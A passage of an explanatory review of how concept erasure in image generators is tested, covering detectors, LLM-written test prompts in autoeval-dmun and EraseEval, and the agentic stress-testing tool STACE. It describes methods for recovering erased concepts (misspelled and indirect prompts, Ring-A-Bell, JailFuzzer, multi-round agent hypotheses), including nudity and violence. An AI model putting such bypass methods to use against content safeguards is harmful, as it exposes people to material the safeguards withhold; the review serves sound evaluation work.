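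The SDXL-Turbo results from Xiahou and colleagues are evidence of such a change. They ran both the classifier and CLIP's forced choice on the original model and five erased models, for four targets. With four-step images, the two detectors' rates differ by an average of 5 points on the original model and 19 points on the erased ones. Part of this increase could occur even if the error rates stayed constant, because false positives matter more when the target is rare. But constant error rates can't explain the parachute results in this table.

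| Share of four-step images with a reported parachute | Classifier | CLIP forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| SAEUron | 82.4% | 74.8% |
| UCE | 63.6% | 87.2% |
| ESD | 17.2% | 67.6% |

SAEUron suppresses a model's internal features while it runs. The classifier detects more parachutes in SAEUron's images than in UCE's, but CLIP detects fewer. If each detector had the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, its detection rate would rise with the true rate, and both detectors would rank the models in the same order. The differences are too large to be chance, so at least one detector's error rates must differ between the two erased models. A tester who applied the same correction to both models could rank them wrongly.

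The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of each erased model's own images. Measuring a specificity of about 95% to within 2 points takes about 460 images without the target, and a well-erased model produces plenty of those. Sensitivity is harder to measure. If the target remains in 2% of the images, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 20 that contain it, and a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a standard error of almost 7 points.

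## Tests written by a language model

A good detector doesn't help a developer whose concept isn't in any test suite. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon et al., 2025) provides 16,000 prompts for each of 33 concepts, but a developer who wants to erase any other concept has to create a new set of prompts.

A language model can write prompts for almost any concept at little cost. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, paid about $30 for the commercial models in a test of 11 erasure methods and 18 concepts. Other testers use a language model for only part of the work. George and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o-mini pick three or four related concepts per target for their retention test. Two tools from 2025, autoeval-dmun and EraseEval, automate most of the test.

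### A ranked list of neighbours

Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) present autoeval-dmun in *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*. The user gives it the name of the target, and the tool makes a list of nearby concepts in four steps:

1. It asks a language model for ten concepts close to the target, three times over.
2. It merges the three answers and removes duplicates.
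3. It shuffles the list and asks the language model to sort it by relevance to the target, again three times.
4. It averages each concept's three positions and keeps the top ten.

The shuffling matters because a language model's ranking can depend on the order in which the items appear.

The original and erased models then generate 30 images of each concept, and the tool compares the two sets using the **kernel inception distance (KID)**. KID uses the same kind of Inception features as FID. With $x$ and $x'$ as the features of two images from the original model, and $y$ and $y'$ as those of two images from the erased model,

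$$\text{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)], \qquad k(a,b) = \left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,a^{\top}b + 1\right)^3$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The first two terms measure how similar the images are within each set, and the last measures how similar they are across the sets. FID needs a large covariance matrix that 30 images can't pin down. KID avoids this problem, though with so few images it is still noisy. It also measures change, which isn't always damage. If the erased model draws Goofy equally well but in front of a different background, KID rises.

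Finally, the tool calculates Spearman's correlation between a concept's position on the list and its KID. Position 1 is the closest concept, so a negative correlation means erasure changed the closest concepts most. Yeats and colleagues erased "Formula 1 car" from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and made the list with three versions of Llama, Meta's family of language models.

| Model that made the list | Correlation, ESD | Correlation, Receler |
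|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | −0.126 | −0.356 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | −0.570 | −0.637 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | −0.672 | −0.636 |

They conclude that rankings from more capable models predict the damage better, but the evidence is rather thin. With ten concepts, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.65 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only one of the six is that strong. The gap between the smallest and largest models could also be due to chance. Each model wrote its own list, so the correlations don't refer to the same ten concepts. On the other hand, all six are negative, and noise in KID would tend to weaken a real relationship. The results fit the earlier finding that close neighbours are damaged most, but I wouldn't use them to choose a language model.

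The ranking was less accurate for Mickey Mouse. After ESD erased Mickey, CLIP classified none of the images as Mickey, and Yeats and colleagues report that the erasure did more damage to characters more similar to him, such as Donald Duck, Goofy and Winnie the Pooh. But the 8-billion-parameter model had ranked Winnie the Pooh only eighth out of ten.

### Getting the concept back without naming it

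The same tool generates prompts meant to bring the target back. Some misspell its name ("Micky Moose"), and others describe it without naming it. The tool sorts and filters these prompts much as it does the neighbours, and CLIP then makes a forced choice between the target and the ten nearby concepts.

Every generated prompt for Mickey Mouse produced more images that CLIP labelled as Mickey than the plain name did, and for half of them the increase was about 30 percentage points. For Van Gogh's style, some prompts raised the rate by 60 to 80 points.

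In another experiment, the researchers applied Ablating Concepts to FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator, so that "Formula 1 car" would produce an ordinary car. CLIP classified each image as either "Formula 1 car" or "car". With the plain name as the prompt, it labeled 100% of the original model's images and 0% of the erased model's images "Formula 1 car". With prompts written by the largest Llama model, the erased model's rate rose to as much as 20%.

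The direct prompt alone would therefore have given a perfect result, but the other prompts gave results that contradict it. It is harder to tell how badly the erasure failed, because the 20% rate is for the most successful prompt and CLIP had only two labels to choose from.

### One score for removal and preservation

Fuchi and Takagi's EraseEval tests both removal and preservation. It needs only prompts and images, so it works on models whose weights are secret. Its three protocols produce four scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores being better.

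**Protocol 1** uses direct prompts. GPT-4o writes an imaginative prompt that names the target, and both the original and the erased model draw it. GPT-4o then describes each picture in words, and a text encoder compares the descriptions. If a developer erases Elon Musk, "a photo of Elon Musk" should still produce a photo of a person, so the two descriptions should be similar apart from his identity. The score is

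$$M_1 = \lambda\,\cos\big(T(\text{description}_{\text{original}}),\; T(\text{description}_{\text{erased}})\big)$$

where $T$ is the text encoder. The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if the target is still in the erased model's picture and 1 otherwise.

**Protocol 2** uses indirect prompts. GPT-4o writes these too, and an image encoder $I$ compares the two pictures directly:

$$M_2 = \lambda\,\cos\big(I(x_{\text{original}}),\; I(x_{\text{erased}})\big)$$

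**Protocol 3** checks unrelated concepts on about 1,000 COCO captions. After simplification, its two scores are

$$M_3 = \min\left(\frac{\text{CLIP score}_{\text{erased}}}{\text{CLIP score}_{\text{original}}},\,1\right), \qquad M_4 = \max\left(0,\,\min\left(2-\frac{\text{CMMD}_{\text{erased}}}{\text{CMMD}_{\text{original}}},\,1\right)\right)$$

CMMD is a distance between real and generated images, like FID but with CLIP's features. $M_4$ reaches zero when erasure doubles this distance.

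The overall score is the geometric mean, $M = (M_1 M_2 M_3 M_4)^{1/4}$, so a zero on any one score makes the overall score zero. The table gives $M$ for four categories of target, and $M_2$ for artistic styles, where the methods did worst. Three of the methods are new here. LocoEdit makes a closed-form edit to selected layers, while SDD and EAP use fine-tuning.

| Method | $M$, objects | $M$, styles | $M$, characters and logos | $M$, celebrities | $M_2$, styles |
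|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 0.877 | 0.790 | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.415 |
| UCE | 0.832 | 0.749 | 0.881 | 0.859 | 0.333 |
| EAP | 0.800 | 0.737 | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.312 |
| MACE | 0.734 | 0.721 | 0.897 | 0.868 | 0.294 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.729 | 0.654 | 0.896 | 0.904 | 0.190 |
| LocoEdit | 0.725 | 0.663 | 0.898 | 0.895 | 0.207 |
| SPM | 0.653 | 0.632 | 0.791 | 0.871 | 0.205 |
| SalUn | 0.633 | 0.688 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.231 |
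| ESD | 0.617 | 0.641 | 0.815 | 0.852 | 0.178 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.611 | 0.668 | 0.801 | 0.844 | 0.215 |
| SDD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.578 |

Fuchi and Takagi conclude that most methods are vulnerable to rephrasing. Seven of the 11 methods scored exactly zero on the indirect prompt for Van Gogh's style, although all of them scored above 0.94 when the prompt named him.

SDD shows why a combined score is useful. It has the best $M_2$ for styles only because it badly damaged the model, whose CLIP score on COCO captions fell to about a third of the original. The geometric mean correctly gives SDD a score of zero.

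SDD's scores also show that $M_1$ fails at its purpose, which is to measure whether the picture still matches the rest of the prompt. SDD's ruined images score about 0.94, while the best methods score about 0.97. This text encoder evidently encodes descriptions of unrelated pictures similarly, so nearly all the information in $M_1$ comes from $\lambda$.

The combined score is also more lenient than it looks, because Fuchi and Takagi average each of the four scores over the concepts before combining them. ESD's $M_2$ is zero for Van Gogh, Monet and Hokusai, so its combined score $M$ for each of these artists should be zero. If we calculate $M$ for each of the four artists first and then average, ESD falls from 0.641 to about 0.23, while Receler falls only from 0.790 to 0.74. Receler's lead is then much larger than in the published table.

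The detection rule is also lenient, because EraseEval sets $\lambda$ to zero only if the target appears in the written description and a second model also detects it. If each check detected 80% of the targets and their errors were independent, the rule would detect only 64%.

Some EraseEval results are hard to reconcile with other tests. ESD scored zero on direct prompts for cats, dogs and frogs, whereas in EMMA about 90% of its images had no detectable target when the prompt named the object. The two tests may have used different variants of ESD, and a long, imaginative prompt may give the model other words to work from. EraseEval also uses only five images per prompt, so its results for any one concept are rough.

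### Does the original model draw the target?

EraseEval first tests whether an indirect prompt makes the original model produce the target. GPT-4o-mini checks the picture, and if the target isn't there, GPT-4o writes another prompt, up to five times. This is a simple form of the multi-round refinement that newer agent-based tests use.

The check is useful, but it made the process less automated. The researchers wrote prompts by hand for four of the 18 concepts (tench, Greg Rutkowski, Pikachu and Homer Simpson) and took those for three celebrities from an existing collection. GPT-4o-mini also helps evaluate the erased model's pictures in protocol 2. If it labelled every painting of a cypress tree a Van Gogh, it would accept a bad prompt and then wrongly count the erasure as a failure.

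Yeats and colleagues report the original model's detection rate for the plain name "Formula 1 car" but not for the generated prompts. Many of those prompts probably wouldn't pass EraseEval's check. The smallest Llama model wrote ten indirect prompts for Mickey Mouse, and the only two that mention a mouse describe it as yellow. Others describe little more than white gloves and black shoes.

Prompts that don't produce the concept even in the original model make erasure look better than it is. Suppose a tester uses ten indirect prompts, and the original model never draws Mickey from four of them. On the other six, the erased model still draws him in 30% of the images. The detection rate over all ten is then only 18%, because the total includes images from the four prompts that wouldn't have produced Mickey even before erasure.

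This may have happened in EraseEval with Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator. SalUn's $M_2$ was zero for the other three artists but 0.92 for him, so his score alone accounts for its style average of 0.231. A similarity of 0.92 means that erasure hardly changed the picture. It seems more likely that the prompt produced little of his style even before erasure, or that the judges couldn't recognize it, than that SalUn removed his style and kept everything else. The same question arises for ESD, SPM and Ablating Concepts, whose style averages also come entirely from Rutkowski.

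### Does the prompt describe the target or something like it?

A prompt can also be too broad, which makes erasure look worse than it is. The largest Llama model wrote one for "Formula 1 car" that begins, "A high-speed, open-wheel racing car with a complex front wing". This fits an IndyCar just as well. If a method removes every Formula 1 car but keeps IndyCars, as the developer wanted, the erased model draws an IndyCar from this prompt. CLIP then has to label the image "Formula 1 car" or "car". It will probably choose "Formula 1 car", so a perfect erasure fails the test. Some of the 20% in the FLUX experiment could be cars of this kind.

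This problem is especially common with styles, because a language model tends to list what an artist painted. The prompts for Van Gogh include a wheat field at dawn and a green hillside with wildflowers, neither of which requires his brushwork. One describes a boat among water lilies, which suggests Monet.

Scott Mahan, Eric Yeats and colleagues address part of this in *Evaluating and Enhancing Generative Model Unlearning with LLM World Knowledge*, a workshop paper in the Computer Vision Foundation's *Machine Unlearning for Vision* (2026). Their tool separates attributes that belong only to the target from those it shares with other things by asking the language model a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody created the attribute exclusively for the target. It classes lightsabers as unique to *Star Wars* and spaceships as shared.

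The example for Mickey Mouse, however, lists no unique attributes. Ears, gloves and trousers each belong to plenty of other characters, and only the combination identifies Mickey. A tester therefore has to check the whole description. One simple way is to show it to people who don't know the target and ask them to name what it describes. The prompt is specific enough if they answer "Mickey Mouse", but not if they give a generic answer like "some racing car".

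### Are the neighbours real neighbours?

The lists that Yeats and colleagues publish contain several kinds of mistake.

| Generated item | Its role in the test | Problem | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Starry Night* | Neighbour of Van Gogh's style | Van Gogh painted it | Preservation looks worse |
| "Disney" | Neighbour of Mickey Mouse | The picture may show Mickey | Preservation looks worse |
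| "A Formula One car takes a sharp turn on a wet track" | Indirect prompt | It names the target | Removal looks better if erasure blocks the name |
| "Formula car" | Misspelling of "Formula 1 car" | It covers other racing series | Removal looks worse |

Two of the three models rank *The Starry Night* as the closest neighbour of Van Gogh's style. The painting is an example of that style, like the ponies among the neighbours of "horse", so the tool counts successful erasure as damage. This mistake also strengthens the correlation between closeness and damage. Yeats and colleagues report that larger models gave stronger correlations for Van Gogh too, but those correlations are less convincing because of the mistake.

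A bad list of neighbours can also distort the removal score, because CLIP's forced choice uses the neighbours as the alternatives. The smallest model left Minnie Mouse off its list for Mickey, so Mickey is the only mouse among the options, and CLIP would probably label any cartoon mouse as Mickey.

Avoiding such mistakes requires deciding which related concepts to erase along with the target. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) have a language model decide this before erasure. It lists coreferent concepts, which are other ways of referring to the target and should also be erased, and distinct concepts, which should remain. For Mickey Mouse, "Walt Disney's most famous mouse" would go on the first list and Minnie Mouse on the second. The researchers use the lists to train their erasure method and also describe a dataset of them, CorefConcept.

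A tester could use the same division for scoring, with prompts from the first list testing removal and prompts from the second testing preservation. *The Starry Night* would then correctly count towards removal. But if the same language model writes the lists for both training and testing, any coreferent it omits will be missing from both, and the test won't detect the gap.

### Ten prompts or one prompt ten times?

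All ten of the smallest model's indirect prompts for Mickey Mouse mention white gloves. Half of the 70-billion-parameter model's prompts put him at a fairytale castle, and half of the largest model's prompts for Van Gogh include cypress trees. If an erased model does not respond to white gloves, it may pass all ten prompts and still draw Mickey from a description of his ears and red shorts.

The misspellings include duplicates too. The largest model's ten misspellings of "Formula 1 car" include "Formul4 1 caR" twice, and others differ only in their capital letters. Stable Diffusion v1.4's text encoder converts everything to lower case, so the ten misspellings would give it only eight different inputs. Removing duplicates with a language model doesn't always work, since "Indycar" and "Indy car" both remained on the smallest model's list of neighbours.

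A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of the cost. If the results of any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten prompts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.2. Generating more variations on the gloves would hardly help, because with this correlation even a thousand prompts are worth no more than 1.25.

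Research on erasing knowledge from language models has run into a related problem. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues argue in *From Chaos to Clarity* that existing benchmarks are fundamentally limited in how they generate test questions from unstructured text. They start instead from a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link connects two things, such as a person and a place of birth. A tester can then count which facts have no question yet. Fuchi and Takagi considered a graph for image concepts but thought it impractical to build one for every possible target, so they assume that GPT-4o learned the same relationships in training. This makes their test easy to extend, but nobody has a list to check the prompts against for gaps.

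Direct evidence about the quality of generated prompts is scarce. Human raters checked the indirect prompts that ChatGPT wrote for EMMA, but neither Yeats and colleagues nor Fuchi and Takagi report a similar check. Filtering for quality can make the repetition worse, because a tool that ranks all its prompts by relevance and keeps the top ten will tend to keep ten versions of the same idea. A tester would do better to ask separately for prompts about the target's appearance, its usual setting and its history, check each prompt on the original model, and keep the best few from each group.

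## Agents that refine their tests over several rounds

EraseEval rewrites an indirect prompt up to five times, stopping once the original model draws the target. The erased model's pictures have no effect on the next prompt. A person testing the erased model by hand would try another approach if a description of Mickey Mouse's clothes produced nothing like him, and would follow up on that description if it produced a partial likeness.

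Some newer tests automate this with agents, which are language models that a program calls repeatedly, with access to tools and the results of earlier attempts. One reason is that developers may tune their methods to a fixed set of prompts, which *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) tries to avoid by continually generating new ones. A fixed set is also tiny compared with the number of ways a model can fail. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched Stable Diffusion v1.5 for minimal sets of concepts that the model draws wrongly, and found more than 247,000.

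In July 2026, Xue and colleagues published STACE (Stress Testing Agents for Concept Erasure), which applies this kind of search to erased models and bases the search on summaries of published research.

### One round of STACE

STACE generates and runs test hypotheses, which are proposed ways of making the erased model show the target, detailed enough for a program to carry out. The user supplies the model itself, so the program can do more than send it prompts.

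Before the first round, a language model writes the research summaries, one for each paper taken from a published survey of attacks on image and text generators and defences against them. Each summary is a short card listing the task, the models tested, the method, the experimental settings and the limitations. STACE stores the cards as vectors so it can look them up by meaning. Xue and colleagues say this works better than searching the full papers, where the relevant details are scattered.

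A round on Mickey Mouse then goes like this:

1. **Specification.** The user asks in ordinary words whether the model still remembers Mickey Mouse. An agent turns the request into a formal specification of the model, the target and the erasure method, and notes what is missing.
2. **Retrieval.** A second agent writes search queries and retrieves up to three cards for each.
3. **Debate.** A proposer drafts a hypothesis from the specification, the cards and the summaries of earlier rounds. A critic then assesses whether it goes beyond the cards, whether STACE's tools can carry it out and whether it is detailed enough. The proposer revises it, with new cards retrieved in response to the criticism.
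4. **Code.** Another agent writes a program for the hypothesis, adapting published code where it can. If the program crashes, the agent uses the error message to repair it.
5. **Detection.** The program generates ten images, and a detector checks each one for the target.
6. **Summary.** An agent records the strategy, the set-up and the outcome. The proposer and the critic both receive this record in the next round.

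By default, STACE runs ten rounds with two rounds of debate in each, so a full test produces 100 images. A final agent then writes the developer a report on all ten hypotheses.

In the first round, the proposer has no earlier results, so it starts from a seed hypothesis. The default seed comes from the card for CRCE, the paper that separates other ways of referring to a target from concepts that should remain. A user can instead supply a seed or reuse a hypothesis that worked on a different model.

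STACE uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the detector for most targets. It accepts a detection only if the model's confidence is at least 80%, a threshold meant to reduce false positives. Xue and colleagues don't report the detector's error rate on these images, and it can't be inferred from the threshold. For nudity, STACE also uses NudeNet, with no confidence threshold.

The agents run on models from several companies, but the proposer and the critic are both versions of xAI's Grok, so the critic may miss some of the same things the proposer misses. The proposer runs at a temperature of 0.7 and the critic at 0.3. A higher temperature makes a language model's output more varied.

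### Measuring the search

Xue and colleagues define five measures, because ordinary detection rates don't measure how quickly an agent finds a failure or whether its programs run. $N$ is the number of rounds, and $k$ is the number of images per round. $E(r_{i,j}, c)$ is 1 if the detector finds the target $c$ in image $j$ of round $i$, and 0 otherwise.

**Success per hypothesis** is the share of rounds in which the detector flags at least one image:

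$$\text{SIR}_H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\,E(r_{i,j},c)=1 \text{ for at least one } j\,\big]$$

**Success per image**, $\text{SIR}_I$, is simply the detection rate over all $N k$ images.

SIR stands for "successful identification rate". Suppose ten hypotheses about Mickey Mouse are tested with ten images each, and only two produce any pictures of him, one three and the other seven. The success rate is 20% per hypothesis and 10% per image. The per-hypothesis rate is much more lenient, because one picture of Mickey is enough for a hypothesis to succeed. If every image had an independent 7% chance of showing him, about half of all hypotheses would count as successes.

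The **earliest successful round** measures speed:

$$\text{EII} = \min\{\,i : \text{the detector flags at least one image in round } i\,\}$$

The formula gives no value when every round fails. The published results use 11 in that case, which strongly affects the averages. For example, UCE's average of 3.0 comes from eight concepts that STACE recovered in the first round and two, Mickey Mouse and Superman, that it never recovered.

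The **execution rate** is the share of rounds in which the program ran successfully. It depends on how clear the hypothesis is and how well the coding agent writes programs.

**Novelty** compares a hypothesis $H$ with every card $P$ in the library $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\text{Nov}(H) = 1 - \max_{P\in\mathcal{L}} \cos(H, P)$$

If the most similar card has a cosine similarity of 0.48 to the hypothesis, the novelty is 0.52.

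### Which concepts STACE recovers

Xue and colleagues used ESD to erase ten concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one per copy of the model, and then compared STACE with five other tests. Each test generated 100 images per concept.

In the simplest test, GPT-5 wrote prompts without any feedback. The coreference prompts, based on CRCE, use other words to refer to the target. Ring-A-Bell estimates the target's direction in CLIP's vector space and searches for prompts that lie in that direction. JailFuzzer uses several agents to alter prompts and evaluate the results. The fifth test is the suite of probes by Lu and colleagues. The table gives success per image.

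| Erased concept | GPT-5 prompts | Coreference prompts | Lu and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell | JailFuzzer | STACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 56% | 94% | 91% | 76% | 95% | 80% |
| Bird | 8% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 91% | 92% |
| Dog | 52% | 90% | 87% | 90% | 42% | 60% |
| Andy Warhol's style | 1% | 9% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Picasso's style | 0% | 7% | 14% | 4% | 8% | 25% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0% | 32% | 57% | 56% | 40% | 90% |
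| Mickey Mouse | 0% | 0% | 11% | 1% | 3% | 20% |
| Superman | 0% | 1% | 12% | 2% | 3% | 17% |
| Nudity | 7% | 38% | 10% | 84% | 52% | 67% |
| Violence | 2% | 28% | 27% | 54% | 69% | 20% |
| Average, as printed | 12.6% | 37.5% | 40.8% | 45.9% | 42.3% | 51.1% |

STACE has the highest average. Its lead over Ring-A-Bell is smaller than it looks, because Ring-A-Bell's ten printed figures average 48.9%. STACE does best on all three styles and both characters, ties with Ring-A-Bell on birds, and trails at least one simpler test on airplanes, dogs, nudity and violence. On violence, even the coreference prompts did better.

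The gains came in cases where simpler tests had found little. A developer who tested the Superman model with coreference prompts would have seen him in only one of 100 images, and might reasonably have called the erasure a success. Xue and colleagues report that STACE produced the most images of Superman himself, while the other tests tended to produce generic comic-book scenes, related characters or parts of his costume.

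STACE may do worse on easy targets partly because it explores. Coreference prompts already brought back the dog in 90% of images, so repeating them would have scored very well. But the critic's feedback directs STACE toward hypotheses that go beyond the cards, and some of these work less well. For dogs, only 60% of the images led to a detection, but nine of the ten hypotheses produced at least one. A tester who wants to find several different failures may prefer this result to a higher detection rate from similar prompts.

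### What the rounds and the debate add

GPT-5's prompts, the most obvious one-shot comparison, averaged 12.6%. Coreference prompts are a fairer comparison because STACE's default seed comes from the same paper. STACE scored higher than they did on Van Gogh's style (90% against 32%), nudity (67% against 38%) and Mickey Mouse (20% against 0%), but 30 points lower on dogs and 14 points lower on airplanes.

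Refinement may not be the only reason for the gains. STACE's programs can interfere with how the model generates a picture, while coreference prompts and JailFuzzer only change the text. Lu and colleagues' suite, which doesn't refine its tests, also goes beyond text, and it did better than coreference prompts on all the styles and characters. To isolate the effect of refinement, a tester would have to give a one-shot system the same tools and number of images.

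Feedback between rounds often seems unnecessary. With ESD trained for 200 epochs, the setting used in the comparison, STACE recovered eight of the ten concepts in round 1, before it had a summary of earlier rounds to learn from. Retrieval and debate could still have helped in that round.

The exceptions were Mickey Mouse, first recovered in round 2, and Superman, first recovered in round 4. These delays could easily be due to luck rather than learning. Two of the ten hypotheses about Mickey succeeded, and three of the ten about Superman. If every round had the same chance of success, the first success would take about five rounds on average for Mickey and a little over three for Superman. Comparing success rates in early and late rounds would be a better test, but Xue and colleagues report only averages over all ten rounds.

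Later rounds can still find a different problem, which would remain if a developer fixed only the first one. For the erased concept "bird", the first round produced fairly realistic birds and the second produced pictures like the illustrations in a biology textbook.

Xue and colleagues tested the debate directly by changing the number of debate rounds. With none, STACE has no critic.

| Debate rounds | Novelty | Success per hypothesis |
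|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.538 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.517 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.514 | 62% |

They conclude that the critic makes hypotheses more effective and more novel. But each success rate comes from about 100 hypotheses, so a five-point difference could well be due to chance, and the whole gain disappeared in the third round of debate. It is safer to conclude that STACE works nearly as well without the critic.

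They also tried reusing successful hypotheses as seeds for testing the model with Picasso's style erased. The default seed succeeded in one round out of ten, and seeds that had worked on "airplane" and on Andy Warhol's style each succeeded in two. The default seed had succeeded in four rounds out of ten on the same target in the main experiment, so the results varied more between two runs of the same set-up than between different seeds.

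### Stronger erasure and other models

STACE's success rate depends heavily on how a developer erased the concept. The table gives averages over the ten concepts, and the number after ESD is the number of training epochs.

| Erasure method | Execution rate | Success per hypothesis | Earliest successful round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-100 | 84% | 69% | 1.5 |
| ESD-200 | 92% | 68% | 1.4 |
| ESD-500 | 71% | 39% | 1.6 |
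| SPM | 96% | 68% | 1.2 |
| EAP | 99% | 59% | 2.1 |
| UCE | 100% | 57% | 3.0 |
| SalUn | 94% | 50% | 1.5 |
| MACE | 73% | 34% | 3.4 |

Doubling ESD's training from 100 to 200 epochs barely changed the success rate, but training for 500 epochs cut it to 39%. ESD's developers trained for 1,000 updates. If an epoch here means one update, even the longest setting is half as long as theirs, and the main comparison used a fairly light erasure.

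Crashes could account for part of the fall. If a program fails, STACE gets no images to check, and the round lowers the success rate just as if the images had shown no trace of the erased concept. Between 200 and 500 epochs, the execution rate dropped by 21 points and the success rate by 29, so crashes can't explain the whole fall. Xue and colleagues suggest that stronger erasure makes hypotheses harder to implement. One possible reason is that the proposer moves on to more complicated ideas after simple ones fail, and complicated programs crash more often.

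MACE resisted best, at 34%. STACE never recovered Superman in ten rounds, but it recovered each of the other nine concepts at least once, which is still a poor result for a developer who needs a concept gone.

STACE did worse on SDXL, the larger version of Stable Diffusion. After 200 epochs of ESD, 32.5% of hypotheses succeeded, compared with 68% on v1.4. The execution rate was 88%, and the first success came in round 3 on average. Xue and colleagues take this to mean that the concepts were more thoroughly erased from SDXL. It could also mean that STACE is worse at testing SDXL, since much of the research it draws on concerns older models. The two averages may also cover different concepts. The SDXL test probably used fewer, since ten concepts with ten rounds each would give a whole-number percentage.

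These rates also depend on how many rounds the agents run. *AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop to test language models against written regulations. As its tests became harder over successive rounds, GPT-5's measured safety rate fell from 72.50% to 36.36%, although the model stayed the same. Two erased models are therefore comparable only if both are tested for the same number of rounds. Even then, STACE writes different hypotheses for each model, so a tester who wants to rank erasure methods would do better to save the successful hypotheses and run the same set on every model.

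### Do the research papers help?

Published papers should help an agent because they describe methods that have already worked, often with code, and make it easier to see whether a proposed test is new. But Xue and colleagues report no run on erased image models without the library of papers, so its contribution there is unknown.

Evidence from another task suggests that giving a model papers can narrow its ideas as well as broaden them. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write 45,000 research ideas on topics in machine learning. They gave the models either the topic alone or the topic plus eight papers, which they chose in five different ways. They measured diversity by the distance between the ideas' vectors.

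Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas written without papers. When the researchers pooled ideas based on different sets of papers, four of the five methods of choosing papers gave 10.2% to 18.1% more diversity than using no papers. The fifth method, whose sets of papers were the most alike, made almost no difference.

They then removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each part of an idea. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers had the largest influence on any part. Order also mattered, with the paper shown first receiving 21.7% to 34.5% of the attribution, compared with 12.5% if all eight had counted equally.

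STACE writes new queries as the debate goes on, which should help if the queries retrieve different cards. If they keep retrieving the same few, ten rounds may produce ten versions of one idea, much as the language models in the previous section kept mentioning Mickey's white gloves. A tester could check this by recording which cards each round retrieves. The size of the effect may well differ between research ideas and tests of erased models.

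The novelty score wouldn't reveal this repetition. It compares each hypothesis with the cards but not with the other nine hypotheses, so ten identical hypotheses could all score 0.8.

The score has other weaknesses. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), distances between vectors capture mostly surface meaning and depend on the collection of texts and the model that makes the vectors. A well-known test can therefore count as novel if it is missing from STACE's library. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) divides raw similarity by a baseline because the raw value can't be read directly as novelty. Xue and colleagues offer a rough scale from preliminary experiments, in which close paraphrases of a card typically scored below 0.4 and hypotheses unrelated to concept erasure scored above 0.9, which puts the default's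 0.517 nearer to the paraphrases.

A hypothesis can also combine two known methods. Each card would then match only half of it, so the highest similarity might be modest even though nothing in the hypothesis is new. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) concludes that research proposals written by language models may be less novel than people had thought. Experts compared the proposals with earlier work, using a scale with a separate level for methods mixed from two or three papers. An unoriginal test that works is still useful to a developer. The novelty score matters mainly for the claim that STACE finds failures that known tests would miss, and the results for styles and characters are better evidence for that.

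### Cheap to search, harder to measure

Xue and colleagues estimate that a successful hypothesis costs $0.192. Each round costs about $0.081, so all ten cost $0.81. The costs per round and per successful hypothesis imply that 42% of hypotheses succeed. That matches the rate in a separate comparison of model sizes but is well below the 68% in the main results. The cost breakdown lists only language models, so it probably excludes the computing time for the images.

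Bigger language models didn't help much. With small, default and large models in the main roles, success per hypothesis was 38%, 42% and 40%. All of the large models' programs ran, compared with 80% of the small models', but each success cost $0.487 instead of $0.118.

*Open Evaluation Agent* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's conclusions with full benchmarks, which STACE's developers did not do. The agent tests image and video generators in general. It picks one aspect of a model's ability, generates a few samples, measures them with a tool, and uses the result to decide what to try next or whether to stop. On T2I-CompBench, which includes tests of whether colours and textures end up on the right objects, the agent needed about 26 images for each ability, while the full benchmark uses 3,000. It took five to eight minutes, compared with two to six and a half hours for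 the full benchmark.

The agent placed each model in one of five levels, from very low to very high. It chose the same level as the full benchmark in 53.8% of trials and came within one level in 96.3%. On a video benchmark, the figures were 44.8% and 81.3%. Coming within one level is a lenient standard, because an agent that always answered "moderate" would meet it for three of the five levels.

The agent did particularly badly on video abilities scored by the percentage of successful samples, which is also how testers score erasure. Tian and colleagues retested two video models with 30 prompts instead of the default three to nine per round. The share of answers within one level rose from 42.5% to 65% for one model and from 52.5% to 60% for the other. Even then, only 27.5% and 20% of answers were exact.

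A few dozen images can therefore show that an erased model still draws Mickey Mouse, but they give only a rough idea of how often. If a tester generates 26 independent images from prompts of one kind and finds no Mickey, the true rate for such prompts could still be as high as 11%.

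## How automated search can give misleading results

A tester who knows a detector's error rates can correct an average detection rate, but that correction isn't enough for an automated search. A search tries many hypotheses, may count a single hit as a success, and builds on whatever seemed to work. False positives therefore have many chances to occur, and each one can influence the next test.

### How searching multiplies false positives

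In STACE, one flagged image out of ten is enough for a hypothesis to succeed. Suppose a hypothesis is empty, so that none of its images contain the target. If the detector has a false positive rate of $f$ and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of $k$ images is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

| False positive rate per image | At least 1 of 10 images flagged | At least 2 of 10 images flagged | At least 1 of 100 images flagged |
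|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.4% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 1.6% | 87% |
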